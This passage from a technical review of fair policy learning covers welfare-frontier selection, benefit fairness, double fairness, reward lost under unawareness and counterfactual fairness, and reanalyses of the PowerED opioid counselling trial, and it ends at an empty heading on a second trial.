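### Choosing among efficient policies

As Bian and colleagues describe the method in Viviano and Bradic's *Fair Policy Targeting* (2023), it first finds the welfare frontier, which is the set of policies for which no other available policy raises one group's average welfare without lowering another's. It then selects the fairest policy in that set. According to Frauen and colleagues, the method covers only linear policies, which base decisions on a weighted sum of the inputs.

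In the student-loan example, lending to a random third of those with high grades is not on the frontier, because both sexes do better when only men with high grades get loans. But if the law forbids the lender to consider sex, lending to a random third is on the frontier, since a larger share would help men and hurt women, and a smaller share would do the opposite. Choosing a policy on the frontier therefore prevents only the losses that the permitted policies could have avoided.

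Plecko and Bareinboim proposed another criterion, benefit fairness, in 2023. Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, define the benefit of an action as the increase in the expected outcome that it brings,

Δ(x, z) = E[R | A = 1, x, z] − E[R | A = 0, x, z].

The criterion then requires

π(1 | x, z) = π(1 | x′, z′) whenever Δ(x, z) = Δ(x′, z′).

People from different groups who would benefit equally must have the same chance of the action, even if their inputs differ. A student loan changes the expected reward by −2 for women with high grades and by +1 for men with high grades, so the lender may treat them differently. In the earlier counselling example, a live call adds one point for anyone, so everyone must have the same chance of a call, and the one-point gap between the groups remains.

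A policy can often satisfy benefit fairness without losing any reward. A clinic that wants the most benefit from a limited number of calls will give them to the patients who benefit most, whatever their group. To be fair in this sense, it only has to break ties at the same rate in each group.

### Fairness in both actions and outcomes

Bian and colleagues ask whether one policy can be fair in both respects, by being unaware and by giving people with the same X the same average outcome, whatever their group. Here w(z, x, a) is the average of the outcome used to judge fairness.

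For a given x, a policy can give each group any average between the results of the two actions. Equal outcomes are therefore possible when the two groups' ranges overlap, and the paper's more technical conditions amount to this. Equal actions are a further restriction. If both groups have the same chance p of receiving the action, the difference in their outcomes is

(1 − p)d₀ + p d₁, where dₐ = w(1, x, a) − w(0, x, a).

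This is zero when p = d₀/(d₀ − d₁), which is a probability only if d₀ and d₁ have opposite signs, meaning that the group that does better without the action does worse with it. If one group does better both with and without the action, no policy can be fair in both respects. Among students with high grades, women are one point ahead of men without loans and two points behind with them, so p = 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, which is the random third from the table.

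When a doubly fair policy exists, it is essentially the only one, so a designer who insists on it cannot look for a higher reward. Usually none exists, and the designer has to compromise. Bian and colleagues measure the two kinds of unfairness by

D₁ = E[(π(1 | X, 1) − π(1 | X, 0))²] and D₂ = E[(w_π(1, X) − w_π(0, X))²],

where w_π is the average outcome under π. They look for policies on which nobody could reduce one score without raising the other, and from these they choose the one with the highest reward. Fairness therefore comes first and reward second, the reverse of Viviano and Bradic's order.

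Minimizing a weighted sum of the two scores can miss good compromises. Suppose three policies have scores (D₁, D₂) of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). With weights α and 1 − α, the middle policy always has a sum of 0.6, while at least one of the others has 0.5 or less, so minimizing the sum never selects the middle policy. Bian and colleagues instead minimize the larger of αD₁ and (1 − α)D₂. With α = 0.5, the middle policy scores 0.3 and the others 0.5. They repeat this for ten values of α and break ties by the smaller total. Because the scores are only estimates, the method also accepts policies that are within a margin κ of the best.

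The team tested the method on the insurance and course records described in the first section. The insurance records cover 18,276 customers. The action is to classify a customer as high or low risk, the reward is the premium minus the claims, and the customer's welfare is the claims minus the premium. The team's premium formula added 20 for one sex, so some of the disparity was built in. The course records cover 335 applicants, all North American undergraduates, and the reward is the chance of working in a startup soon afterwards. Without a cap, the best policy would have been to admit everyone, which is perfectly fair in its actions, so the team limited admissions to 179, the number admitted in the records.

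| Policy | Insurance: reward | D₁ | D₂ | Course: reward | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Fair actions only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Fair outcomes only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Double fairness | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

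Double fairness increased the insurer's average loss per customer by 0.78, or 8 per cent. The typical difference in welfare between a man and a woman with the same record (the square root of D₂) fell from about 1.07 to 0.42. The policy that was fair only in its actions lost slightly more reward and left a larger difference in outcomes, so on these data, targeting outcomes as well added nothing to the loss from making actions fair.

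The course results are less convincing. Double fairness lost only 0.01 in reward, compared with 0.08 for fair actions alone. But the fair-actions policy scored better on both D₁ and D₂, so by the paper's definition the double-fairness policy is not one of the best compromises. The margin κ probably explains why the method accepted it. The formula the team used for the insurance data gives a margin of about 0.26 for 335 people, far above both of the double-fairness policy's scores. Much of that policy's apparent advantage in reward may therefore come from allowing more unfairness.

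### Disparities that build up over time

A loan can change a borrower's credit score, which affects the next application. Lear and Zhang add up each person's gains in score over a series of decisions and compare the groups' average totals. They then separate the gap into parts by comparing three quantities for each group: V_π, the total gain under the policy; V_none, the total if nobody received a loan; and V_mix. In this last, hypothetical case, scores move as they do under the policy, but each step counts only the gain that would have followed a refusal. The total is

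V_π = (V_π − V_mix) + (V_mix − V_none) + V_none.

The first bracket is the direct effect, the immediate gain from loans. The second is the indirect effect, which arises because earlier loans moved people to different scores. Lear and Zhang call the last term spurious because it would occur even without loans.

Suppose the three quantities are 10, 6 and 4 points in group 0, and 5, 4 and 3 in group 1. The groups' totals differ by 5 points. The direct effect accounts for (10 − 6) − (5 − 4) = 3 of those points, and the indirect and spurious effects account for 1 each. A lender who looked only at the total could not tell that most of the gap came from who received loans and how much those people benefited.

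Benefit fairness, which gives equal chances of a loan to people who would benefit equally from it, removes the direct part of the gap if those benefits are distributed identically in the two groups. Otherwise, it will usually leave a direct gap, and a lender has to choose between benefit fairness and removing that gap.

Lear and Zhang tested their method in a simulated loan market, with repayment rates estimated from two lending datasets. A score rose by one point after a repaid loan and fell by one after a default, and it could also drift by itself. Penalizing the squared gap in total gains reduced that gap more than three comparison methods did, and the bank's profit stayed fairly close to its profit under those methods. Adding a penalty for breaches of benefit fairness tended to lower profit. Training reduced the direct effect more than the indirect one.

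These results depend on what counts as a gain. The simulation measures gains by the cube of the score, on the grounds that progress is harder at higher levels, so a rise from 5 to 6 counts 13 times as much as a rise from 1 to 2. Equal gains also preserve any initial gap. Lear and Zhang propose adding that gap to the total in an extension, so that the policy has to make up for it.

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, also penalize disparity during training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Their version, fair-PPO, adds the penalty

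α Σ |difference in rewards so far| + β Σ |difference in predicted future rewards|,

summed over pairs of players from different groups. The team tested it in a computer game whose players plant, ripen and eat berries. Half of the players could move only every second turn, and this impairment was the sensitive attribute.

With the best settings, fair-PPO cut the demographic disparity, the reward gap between the two kinds of player, by 50 to 60 per cent. Under the four fairest of these policies, unimpaired players lost 45 to 56 per cent of their rewards and impaired players lost 44 to 53 per cent. The penalty was supposed to help the impaired players, though La Malfa and colleagues present these losses as a sacrifice that both groups share. Halving everyone's rewards would by itself halve the gap without improving the impaired players' position relative to the others, so a reduction of 50 to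 60 per cent is little evidence that the method helped them.

### Treating similar people differently, and levelling down

Critics object that equal outcomes may require unequal treatment of similar people. In the student-loan example, supporters can reply that men and women with the same grades are not similar in the way that matters, because a loan helps the men and harms the women. That reply fails in the counselling example, where calling only group 1 closes the gap but denies calls to patients in group 0 who have the same pain and would benefit just as much. Supporters then have to argue that a group that started with worse results has a stronger claim to receive help.

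This argument is more persuasive for some outcomes than for others. Gultchin and colleagues doubt that a hospital should consider group differences in recovery when it could save as many lives as possible. But they think a society might reasonably accept less total wealth in return for a narrower gap between groups. They add that an algorithm cannot make such judgements. In US lending, the ban on using race or sex may rule out targeting group outcomes regardless of these judgements.

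Treating everyone alike can sometimes narrow a gap in group outcomes. The job-training program could offer transport and childcare to every participant, which would most help the group whose members more often drop out for lack of them. But this is a new action that the old records may not cover, so the program would have to try it to learn its effect.

The other objection is that a policy can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Causal rules face a similar objection, since Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that these rules can exclude policies that are better for everyone concerned. A penalty on the gap can favour levelling down when its weight λ is greater than the better-off group's share of the population, s. Lowering that group's average by one point reduces V by s and narrows the gap by one point, so the penalized objective changes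 by λ − s. If λ is greater than s, the objective improves although nobody has gained. With two groups of equal size, this happens whenever λ is above 0.5.

A designer can avoid this by choosing only from the welfare frontier, or by giving the worse-off group more weight instead of penalizing the gap. An objective such as V₀ + 2V₁ favours group 1, but it falls whenever one group loses and the other gains nothing. The designer can also require that no group do worse than under the old policy.

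Each of these safeguards depends on which policies the designer may consider. In the simulated loan data of Frauen and colleagues, group 1's loss came from pursuing equal results and equal treatment together. The max-min goal alone would not have required it, because a policy that used Z could have met that goal without making either group worse off.

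## What determines the reward each rule gives up

A fairness rule lowers a policy's reward only by changing decisions, so the loss depends on how many decisions change and how much reward each change loses. For a yes-or-no action, a short formula combines these two quantities.

### The loss from leaving out the attribute

Let τ(x, z) be the benefit of a treatment, the increase in expected reward written Δ(x, z) under benefit fairness. (Here τ no longer stands for the fairness threshold of F-UCB.) Suppose that a clinic can treat as many people as it likes. The unrestricted policy treats everyone with a positive τ, which raises the average reward by E[max(τ, 0)] compared with treating nobody. The unaware policy knows only X, so it treats everyone at a given x if their average benefit, E[τ | X = x], is positive. Its reward loss is therefore

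E[max(τ, 0)] − E[max(E[τ | X], 0)].

To see when this is zero, take the people who share one value of x. If treatment helps both groups at that x, both policies treat everyone. If it harms both groups, neither policy treats anyone. The loss is zero either way, even if one group benefits ten times as much as the other. Unawareness costs something only where the attribute flips the best decision, so that treatment helps one group and harms the other. If the groups make up shares p₀ and p₁ of the people at x and have benefits τ₀ and τ₁ of opposite sign, the loss at that x is

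min(p₀|τ₀|, p₁|τ₁|).

The unaware policy must make the same decision for both groups, and that decision is wrong for the group with less total reward at stake.

In the earlier loan example, a loan earned 10 from group 0 and lost 5 on group 1. Without postcodes, unawareness gives up min(0.5 × 10, 0.5 × 5) = 2.5 per applicant. With postcodes, it gives up min(0.2 × 10, 0.8 × 5) = 2 in the north and min(0.8 × 10, 0.2 × 5) = 1 in the south, or 1.5 on average. The postcode reduces the loss because it lets the lender refuse most of group 1. With a perfect proxy, the loss would be zero because the unaware policy would refuse exactly the people the unrestricted policy refuses.

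In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) derive a similar loss in medicine. They conclude that patients of every race generally have worse expected health when clinicians ignore race, no matter how imperfectly the recorded categories reflect ancestry or social conditions.

Leaving out the sensitive attribute can give up all of the reward. In an example from *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019), the same value of X indicates different things in the two groups, so a bank that cannot use the attribute cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones. It finds every loan too risky and lends to nobody, which leaves both groups and the bank worse off.

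The loss can also be tiny. In the study of disease screening by Coots and colleagues, one unit is the benefit of treating or screening one person who has the disease. For cardiovascular disease, leaving out race reduced the benefit by 2.0 units per 10,000 people, while the race-blind model still gained 388 compared with treating nobody. For lung cancer, the loss was 1.76 and the gain was 158.

A rule can change many decisions and still lose little reward. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, compared two versions of a calculator for urinary infections in young children. The newer version omits race and adds the duration of the fever and any earlier infection. It changed the advice on taking a urine sample by catheter for 77 of 292 children, but expected utility fell only from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The new inputs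 may have made up for some of the lost information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping race.

### When places are limited

If the clinic can treat only a share b of people, it treats those with the highest benefits and stops at the cutoff c where the places run out. Its gain is then

E[max(τ − c, 0)] + bc.

The unaware policy's gain has the same form, but uses E[τ | X] instead of τ and has its own cutoff. The attribute now matters whenever it moves someone across the cutoff, even if treatment would help everyone.

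Coots and colleagues illustrate the difference with statins, which guidelines recommend at a risk of 7.5 per cent. If statins were limited to people above 12 per cent, about a quarter of the sample, the race-blind model would yield 533 units per 10,000 Black patients, and using race would add about 80. But treating one patient would then mean refusing another, and the race-aware model would give lower priority to some Hispanic, Asian and white patients. Scarcity therefore limits the conclusion of Manski and colleagues that patients of every race do better when clinicians use race.

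### The loss from counterfactual fairness

Under counterfactual fairness, U takes the place of X. If X and Z together determine U, as they do in the pain example, a policy is counterfactually fair exactly when its decisions depend on U alone. With no limit on places, the reward loss of the best such policy is

E[max(τ, 0)] − E[max(E[τ | U], 0)].

The reward given up is zero if switching Z would never change the best decision for anyone with a given U. If U has the same distribution in both groups, E[τ | U] is the average of the benefits a person would have under each value of Z, weighted by group size.

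Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove the corresponding result for predicting an outcome Y. The best counterfactually fair prediction is the same kind of average, taken over the ordinary predictions for a person's real and counterfactual inputs. Compared with the best unrestricted prediction, it raises the mean squared error by

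P(Z = 0) P(Z = 1) E[(E[Y | U, Z = 1] − E[Y | U, Z = 0])²].

The increase depends only on how strongly the attribute affects the outcome once U is fixed. No better algorithm can avoid it.

Unawareness averages benefits over people with the same X, while counterfactual fairness averages them over people with the same U. A policy based on X may be impossible to reproduce using U alone, and vice versa, so neither rule always gives up less reward than the other.

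### Three cases

Suppose a clinic can treat half of all people, who belong to two groups of equal size. In each group, U is equally likely to be 3, 4, 5 or 6. The reward is a person's benefit if they are treated and zero otherwise.

In Case A, X = U − 2Z is a biased report of need, and the benefit is U. The unrestricted policy uses Z to correct the report and treats everyone with a U of 5 or 6, which earns (5 + 6 + 5 + 6)/8 = 2.75 per head. This policy depends only on U, so it is already counterfactually fair. Without Z, a report of 4 could come from someone with a U of 4 or 6, and the best unaware policy treats everyone who reports at least 4. It earns 2.625 per head, less than the unrestricted policy, because it treats people from group 0 with a benefit of 4 in place of people from group 1 with a benefit of 5.

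In Case B, X is still U − 2Z, but the benefit is now X, so the attribute lowers the benefit. The unrestricted policy treats everyone with an X of at least 4 and does not need Z, so the unaware policy is identical. The counterfactually fair policy treats people with a U of 5 or 6. It therefore treats some people from group 1 with a benefit of 3 instead of people from group 0 with a benefit of 4.

In Case C, Z has no effect on X, which equals U − 2 and ranges from 1 to 4 in both groups. The benefit of treatment is X + 2(1 − Z), so people in group 0 gain two points more than people in group 1 with the same X. The unaware and counterfactually fair policies are the same because X and U contain the same information.

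| Case | Policy | Value | Treated in groups 0 and 1 | Action gap | Outcome gap | Discordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unrestricted | 2.75 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Unaware | 2.625 | 75% and 25% | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| A | Counterfactually fair | 2.75 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Unrestricted | 2.375 | 75% and 25% | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| B | Unaware | 2.375 | 75% and 25% | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
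| B | Counterfactually fair | 2.25 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Unrestricted | 2.375 | 75% and 25% | 0.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| C | Unaware | 2.25 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Counterfactually fair | 2.25 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Cases A and B look identical in X and Z but differ in the benefits of treatment. Among people with an X of 3, treatment brings 3 points to group 0 and 5 to group 1 in Case A, but 3 points to both groups in Case B. An auditor who studied only X and Z therefore could not tell which rule would give up more reward, however many records there were. An analyst can estimate the benefits from past rewards if those rewards are accurate.

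If the recorded rewards share the bias in X, the comparison can rank the policies in the wrong order. Suppose the true benefit is U but the records show X. The analyst would believe that Case B applied and report that counterfactual fairness gave up 0.125 in reward. It would actually earn 0.125 more than the policy with the highest recorded reward. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify conditions under which the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one in an unbiased population. One is that the bias came from selecting people for the records by their inputs. They find no straightforward conditions for mismeasured outcomes, as in this example.

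Cases B and C have the same benefits, U − 2Z for every person, and differ only in whether X reflects the effect of Z. In Case B, leaving out Z gives up no reward because the decisions stay the same, with group 0 still getting three quarters of the places. In Case C, the same rule lowers the reward by 0.125 and closes the action gap. A small loss of reward from leaving out Z may therefore mean only that the remaining inputs already contain the same information.

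In Case A, the unrestricted policy gives both groups an average gain of 2.75. Leaving out the attribute creates a gap between them, raising group 0's average gain to 3.75 and lowering group 1's to 1.5. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in fitted policies, where including the sensitive attribute produced fairer allocations than excluding it for both additional outcomes.

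In Case C, both fair policies treat half of each group, but the average gain is 2.75 in group 0 and 1.75 in group 1. To close this gap while filling every place, the clinic would have to treat about 36 per cent of group 0 and 64 per cent of group 1. This would lower the value by 0.34, to about 2.04, while either of the other rules lowers it by 0.125.

### Dividing the loss among causal paths

The formula for counterfactual fairness gives a single total for the reward given up by blocking every path. Plecko and Bareinboim's *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* splits the total loss from removing the attribute's influence on a prediction into parts due to the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The spurious effect comes from background characteristics, such as age, that differ between the groups but are not caused by Z.

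Choose a set S of effects to remove, and let f_S be the most accurate predictor that sets those effects to zero and keeps the others as large as they are in the real outcome. The path-specific excess loss of moving from S to a larger set S′ is

PSEL(S → S′) = E[loss of f_S′] − E[loss of f_S],

where the loss is a measure of prediction error. If a designer removes the direct, then the indirect, then the spurious effect, each step's excess loss starts where the last one ended. The intermediate terms cancel, and the three losses add up to the total.

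The loss attributed to each effect depends on the order in which the effects are removed. In the paper's linear example with every coefficient set to 1, Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the mediator is M = Z + e, and the outcome is Y = Z + M plus noise, where e has mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor is Z + M. Removing the direct effect first leaves M and adds 0.5 to the mean squared error. Removing the indirect effect next leaves a prediction of 0 and adds another 2.5. In the opposite order, each step adds 1.5. The total is 3 either way, though the paper's formula mistakenly halves one term and would give 2.5. Plecko and Bareinboim average over all the orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value. This assigns a loss of 1 to the direct effect and 2 to the indirect effect.

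The causal fairness/utility ratio is the average change in the gap between the groups' mean predictions divided by the average loss. In the example, each effect contributes 1 to the gap, so removing the direct effect narrows the gap by 1 per unit of loss and removing the indirect effect narrows it by 0.5.

These losses also depend on which predictors the designer may use. The example allows only sums of Z and M with no constant term. A constant prediction of 1 would lower the total loss from 3 to 2. The predictor M − Z + 1 has a loss of only 1, as the formula of Zhou and colleagues implies, and it is counterfactually fair because M − Z equals e. But its direct effect is −1 and its indirect effect is +1, so a rule that requires each effect to be zero excludes it. Blocking each path can therefore lead to a higher loss than requiring that the paths together have no effect.

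Plecko and Bareinboim apply the method to three datasets: 2018 census data on salaries, with sex as the attribute; COMPAS records, with race; and credit records, with sex. For the salary data, they measure the typical error in predicting the logarithm of salary. For the other two, the loss is the fall in AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random person who reoffends or defaults above a random person who does not. The table gives the range of results that *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* reports for the different orders of removal. A positive number in the last column means that the gap narrows.

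| Data | Effect removed | Added loss | Narrowing of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Direct | −0.01 to 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Salaries | Indirect | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| Salaries | Spurious | 0.02 to 0.03 | −0.07 to −0.06 |
| COMPAS | Direct | −0.04 to 0 | −0.01 |
| COMPAS | Indirect | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS | Spurious | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Credit | Direct or spurious | 0 to 0.01 | 0 |
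| Credit | Indirect | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the salary data, removing the direct effect of sex narrowed the gap most and gave up almost no reward. This result doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that fairness and utility are almost always in tension. On COMPAS, removing the indirect and spurious effects led to average losses of about 0.12 and 0.06, giving ratios of about 0.4 and 0.5. The difference between these ratios is small, considering that the loss from removing the spurious effect tripled from one order of removal to another.

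Some of the losses are negative, although a constraint might not be expected to increase reward. Sampling error could explain this. It could also happen because each predictor must preserve the effects it does not remove, so removing a larger set of effects replaces some constraints instead of only adding new ones.

The ratio is least reliable when removing an effect loses almost no reward, because a small error in the estimated loss then changes the ratio greatly. When the loss is exactly zero, the paper defines the ratio as zero, which would rank a reduction in the gap that loses no reward below one that loses a lot. A designer should look at the loss and the change in the gap separately before comparing ratios.

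The size of the loss can also matter in law. According to *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, some European Court of Justice rulings have relied on a sufficient loss of accuracy to support a claim of business necessity, the defence that an organization needs a practice despite its unequal effects.

### From predictions to policies

The additive method also applies to policies. With value in place of prediction error, the path-specific loss is the reward given up at each step, and these losses still add up to the total. A designer can also apply the averaging method of Zhou and colleagues to policies by predicting a person's benefit under each value of Z, averaging the predictions and treating the people with the highest averages. In Case B, someone with a U of 5 would have a benefit of 5 in group 0 and 3 in group 1, so the average is 4.

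The loss in reward can differ in size from the added prediction error, because prediction errors reduce a policy's reward only when they change its decisions. By the squared-error formula, making predictions of the benefit counterfactually fair adds no error in Case A and adds 1 in Cases B and C. The reward loss in Cases B and C is only 0.125, and it would be zero if the clinic could treat everyone, because every benefit is positive.

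A small prediction error does guarantee a small reward loss. Because max(τ, 0) = (τ + |τ|)/2, the loss cannot exceed half the average absolute difference between τ and its fair prediction, and the same limit holds when places are scarce. In Cases B and C the limit is 0.5, four times the actual loss. A fall in AUROC is an even weaker guide to reward, because AUROC summarizes the ranking at every cutoff and a policy uses only one. The 0.12 fall in AUROC on COMPAS does not measure how many people a court would wrongly detain or release.

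Equal average predictions do not guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose everyone in one group has a predicted benefit of 4, while half of the other group has 1 and half has 7, so both groups average 4. A cutoff of 5 excludes everyone in the first group and treats half of the second. A designer who uses the fairness/utility ratio for policies therefore has to choose whether to count the action gap or the outcome gap. In Case B, counterfactual fairness reduces the action gap by 0.5 and the outcome gap by 1.75 while giving up 0.125 of reward, so the ratio is 4 for the action gap and 14 for the outcome gap. In Case A, leaving out Z gives up the same reward but widens the action gap by 0.5, so the ratio for that gap is −4.

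Estimation errors also affect decisions more abruptly than predictions. Zhou and colleagues prove that if every estimated counterfactual input is within ε of the truth, a person's predictions under the two values of Z differ by at most Lε, where L limits how fast the prediction changes with the input. But however small ε is, the treatment cutoff can fall between those two predictions, so that the person gets treatment under one value of Z and not the other.

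## Experiments that run both rules on the same data

Two teams, Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, compare an unaware policy with a counterfactually fair one on records from PowerED, the counselling trial. Wang and colleagues test their additive method, which corrects each patient's inputs by the average difference between groups. Zhang and colleagues test both that method and their own rank method, which looks up the value at the same rank in the other group. Both teams also train an unrestricted policy and include one that picks calls at random.

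### The trial and its reward

*An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes the original trial, which enrolled adults who had visited one of two emergency departments in Michigan for pain and had recently misused prescription opioids. The paper analyzes the 228 patients whose calls the learning system chose, while the two fairness analyses cover 207.

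Up to five times a week, an automated call asked patients about the past 24 hours. Those who had taken opioids said how often they had taken more than prescribed to relieve pain, used someone else's pills, or taken opioids for other problems such as poor sleep. "Not at all" scored 3, "once or twice" 2 and "several times" 1. With q₁, q₂ and q₃ for a patient's average answers over the week, the reward is

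R = (q₁ − 1) + (q₂ − 1) + (q₃ − 1).

It runs from 0 to 6. A patient who took extra pills once or twice a day but avoided the other two behaviours earns 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A patient who took no opioids all week earns 6, however much pain they were in.

Both teams discount each later week by a factor of 0.9, so no policy can have a value above 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. This limit is for a program that never ends; over 12 weeks, the maximum is about 43. A value of 57 corresponds to a weekly reward of 5.7, and a difference of half a point in value corresponds to only 0.05 points a week.

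This reward leaves out the counsellors' time. The trial's algorithm chose an automated call whenever it predicted that a live call would work no better, and as it learned, the share of live calls fell from 33.5 per cent in the first five weeks to 16.4 per cent after 125 weeks. The policies in the fairness analyses can give every patient a live call every week. The results therefore don't cover the case where giving one patient a live call means another goes without, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

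### How many decisions depend on the attribute

Each team trained its policies on 80 per cent of the patients and evaluated them on the rest. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over 10 runs, and Zhang and colleagues over 50. The table shows discordance, the share of decisions that would change if the patient's attribute were switched.

| Analysis and policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
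|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: unrestricted | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Wang and colleagues: unaware | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Wang and colleagues: additive method | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Zhang and colleagues: unrestricted | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Zhang and colleagues: unaware | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Zhang and colleagues: additive method | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
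| Zhang and colleagues: rank method | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In the first analysis, leaving out the attribute accounts for 78 to 98 per cent of the additive method's reduction. In the second, it accounts for 81 to 88 per cent of the rank method's reduction for education, age and ethnicity, and for sex it achieves a larger reduction than the rank method does.

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their method greatly improved fair access to counsellors holds when the method is compared with the unrestricted policy. The improvement over the unaware policy is modest, and that comparison is more relevant because the trial's own system did not use these attributes. For ethnicity, discordance falls from 0.21 to 0.16, which means that about 1.9 of a patient's 12 calls would change instead of about 2.5. Some of those changes would be from one type of automated call to the other, which discordance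 counts as heavily as the loss of a live call.

The result for sex illustrates when a causal correction can make decisions more dependent on a sensitive attribute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little relation to the pain scores, so leaving it out removes nearly all of its influence. The correction then has little left to remove, and its estimation errors make some decisions depend on sex again.

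Zhang and colleagues also adapted two causal methods designed for one-off decisions. These methods correct each week's inputs without using the patient's history, and their discordance ranged from 0.14 to 0.20. They did worse than the unaware policy for sex and ethnicity and at best slightly better for education, so a causal correction may not be worth making if it ignores how the attribute's effects carry over from week to week.

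### Reward in the trial

Both teams estimated value with fitted Q evaluation, which resembles fitted Q iteration but predicts the rewards of a given policy instead of searching for the best one.

| Analysis and policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: unrestricted | 57.09 | 57.29 | 57.20 | 56.87 |
| Wang and colleagues: unaware | 57.01 | 57.21 | 56.96 | 57.00 |
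| Wang and colleagues: additive method | 57.05 | 57.11 | 56.95 | 56.93 |
| Wang and colleagues: random | 56.61 | 56.66 | 56.53 | 56.54 |
| Zhang and colleagues: unrestricted | 57.25 | 57.35 | 57.49 | 57.26 |
| Zhang and colleagues: unaware | 57.38 | 57.47 | 57.49 | 57.36 |
| Zhang and colleagues: additive method | 57.28 | 57.36 | 57.37 | 57.19 |
| Zhang and colleagues: rank method | 57.27 | 57.41 | 57.28 | 57.26 |
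| Zhang and colleagues: random | 57.04 | 57.04 | 57.02 | 56.92 |

Choosing calls at random earns 0.33 to 0.67 less reward than the unrestricted policy in the first analysis and 0.21 to 0.47 less in the second. These gaps are so small that a fairness rule can hardly lose much reward. The unaware and causal policies differ by at most 0.21, while the standard deviation between runs is as high as 0.51 in the first analysis and 0.77 in the second.

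In the second analysis, the unaware policy matches or beats the unrestricted one for all four attributes. The best unrestricted policy cannot be worse than the best unaware one, so any advantage for the unaware policy must come from estimation error or from spurious patterns that the unrestricted policy learned from a small dataset.

More runs would not settle the matter, because every run uses the same 207 patients. Repeating the analysis only averages out chance differences in how they are split into training and test sets. Each test set has about 41 patients. Two thirds of the patients in the original trial were women, so a typical test set would include about 14 men. Five per cent of the county's residents are Hispanic, and if the same were true of the patients, about ten of the 207 would be Hispanic, with about two in each test set.

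The estimates may also be biased because the fairness analyses omit some of the information the algorithm used to choose calls. The analyses use only weekly pain and its interference with daily life. Piette and colleagues list other inputs, including each patient's opioid misuse and pain at the start of the trial, the number of substances they used, and how many sessions they had completed. If the algorithm gave more live calls to patients with a history of heavy misuse, who also tended to have lower rewards, live calls would look less useful than they were. Adding the missing inputs, which were recorded, would remove this problem.

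### The trial rebuilt with known counterfactuals

Computer-generated patients avoid some of these difficulties. Zhang and colleagues fitted neural networks to the trial data, used them to generate records for 1,000 patients over 11 weeks, and trained each policy on those records. They then tested the policies on 10,000 more generated patients. The true counterfactuals are available for these patients, so discordance can be computed without estimating a separate model. The last three columns give the value lost relative to the unrestricted policy.

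| Attribute | Discordance: unrestricted | Unaware | Rank method | Loss: unaware | Rank method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.280 | 0.168 | 0.109 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.300 |
| Age | 0.575 | 0.155 | 0.113 | 0.040 | 0.084 | 0.375 |
| Sex | 0.505 | 0.118 | 0.099 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.570 |
| Ethnicity | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.157 | 0.526 |

The rank method earns less reward than unawareness for every attribute. With 50 replications, the difference is more than four standard errors for education, age and ethnicity, and about two for sex. For education, the rank method has about a third less discordance than unawareness, but loses 14 per cent of the unrestricted policy's advantage over random choice. For ethnicity, it also has higher discordance than unawareness. The two one-off corrections do best for ethnicity, with discordance of 0.053 and 0.064 and slightly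 more reward than the unaware policy.

These losses are tiny in practice. The largest, 0.157 over 11 weeks, is about 0.02 points a week on the six-point scale. Even the unrestricted policy beats random choice by less than 0.1 points a week. In this model of the trial, the kind of call a patient receives barely affects the recorded risk of misuse, so the small losses are weak evidence about programs where the choice of action matters more. Patients may still value talking to a counsellor for reasons the reward does not capture.

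Wang and colleagues rebuilt the trial in a similar way and varied the attribute's influence by adding a constant to one group's pain scores. The unrestricted policy had high discordance throughout. The unaware policy's discordance rose with the size of the constant, because the pain scores became better predictors of group membership. The additive method had lower discordance than either policy, but the test favoured it, because the generated scores were a predicted average plus normally distributed noise, which is the form the method assumes.

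### A second trial, with medical interns

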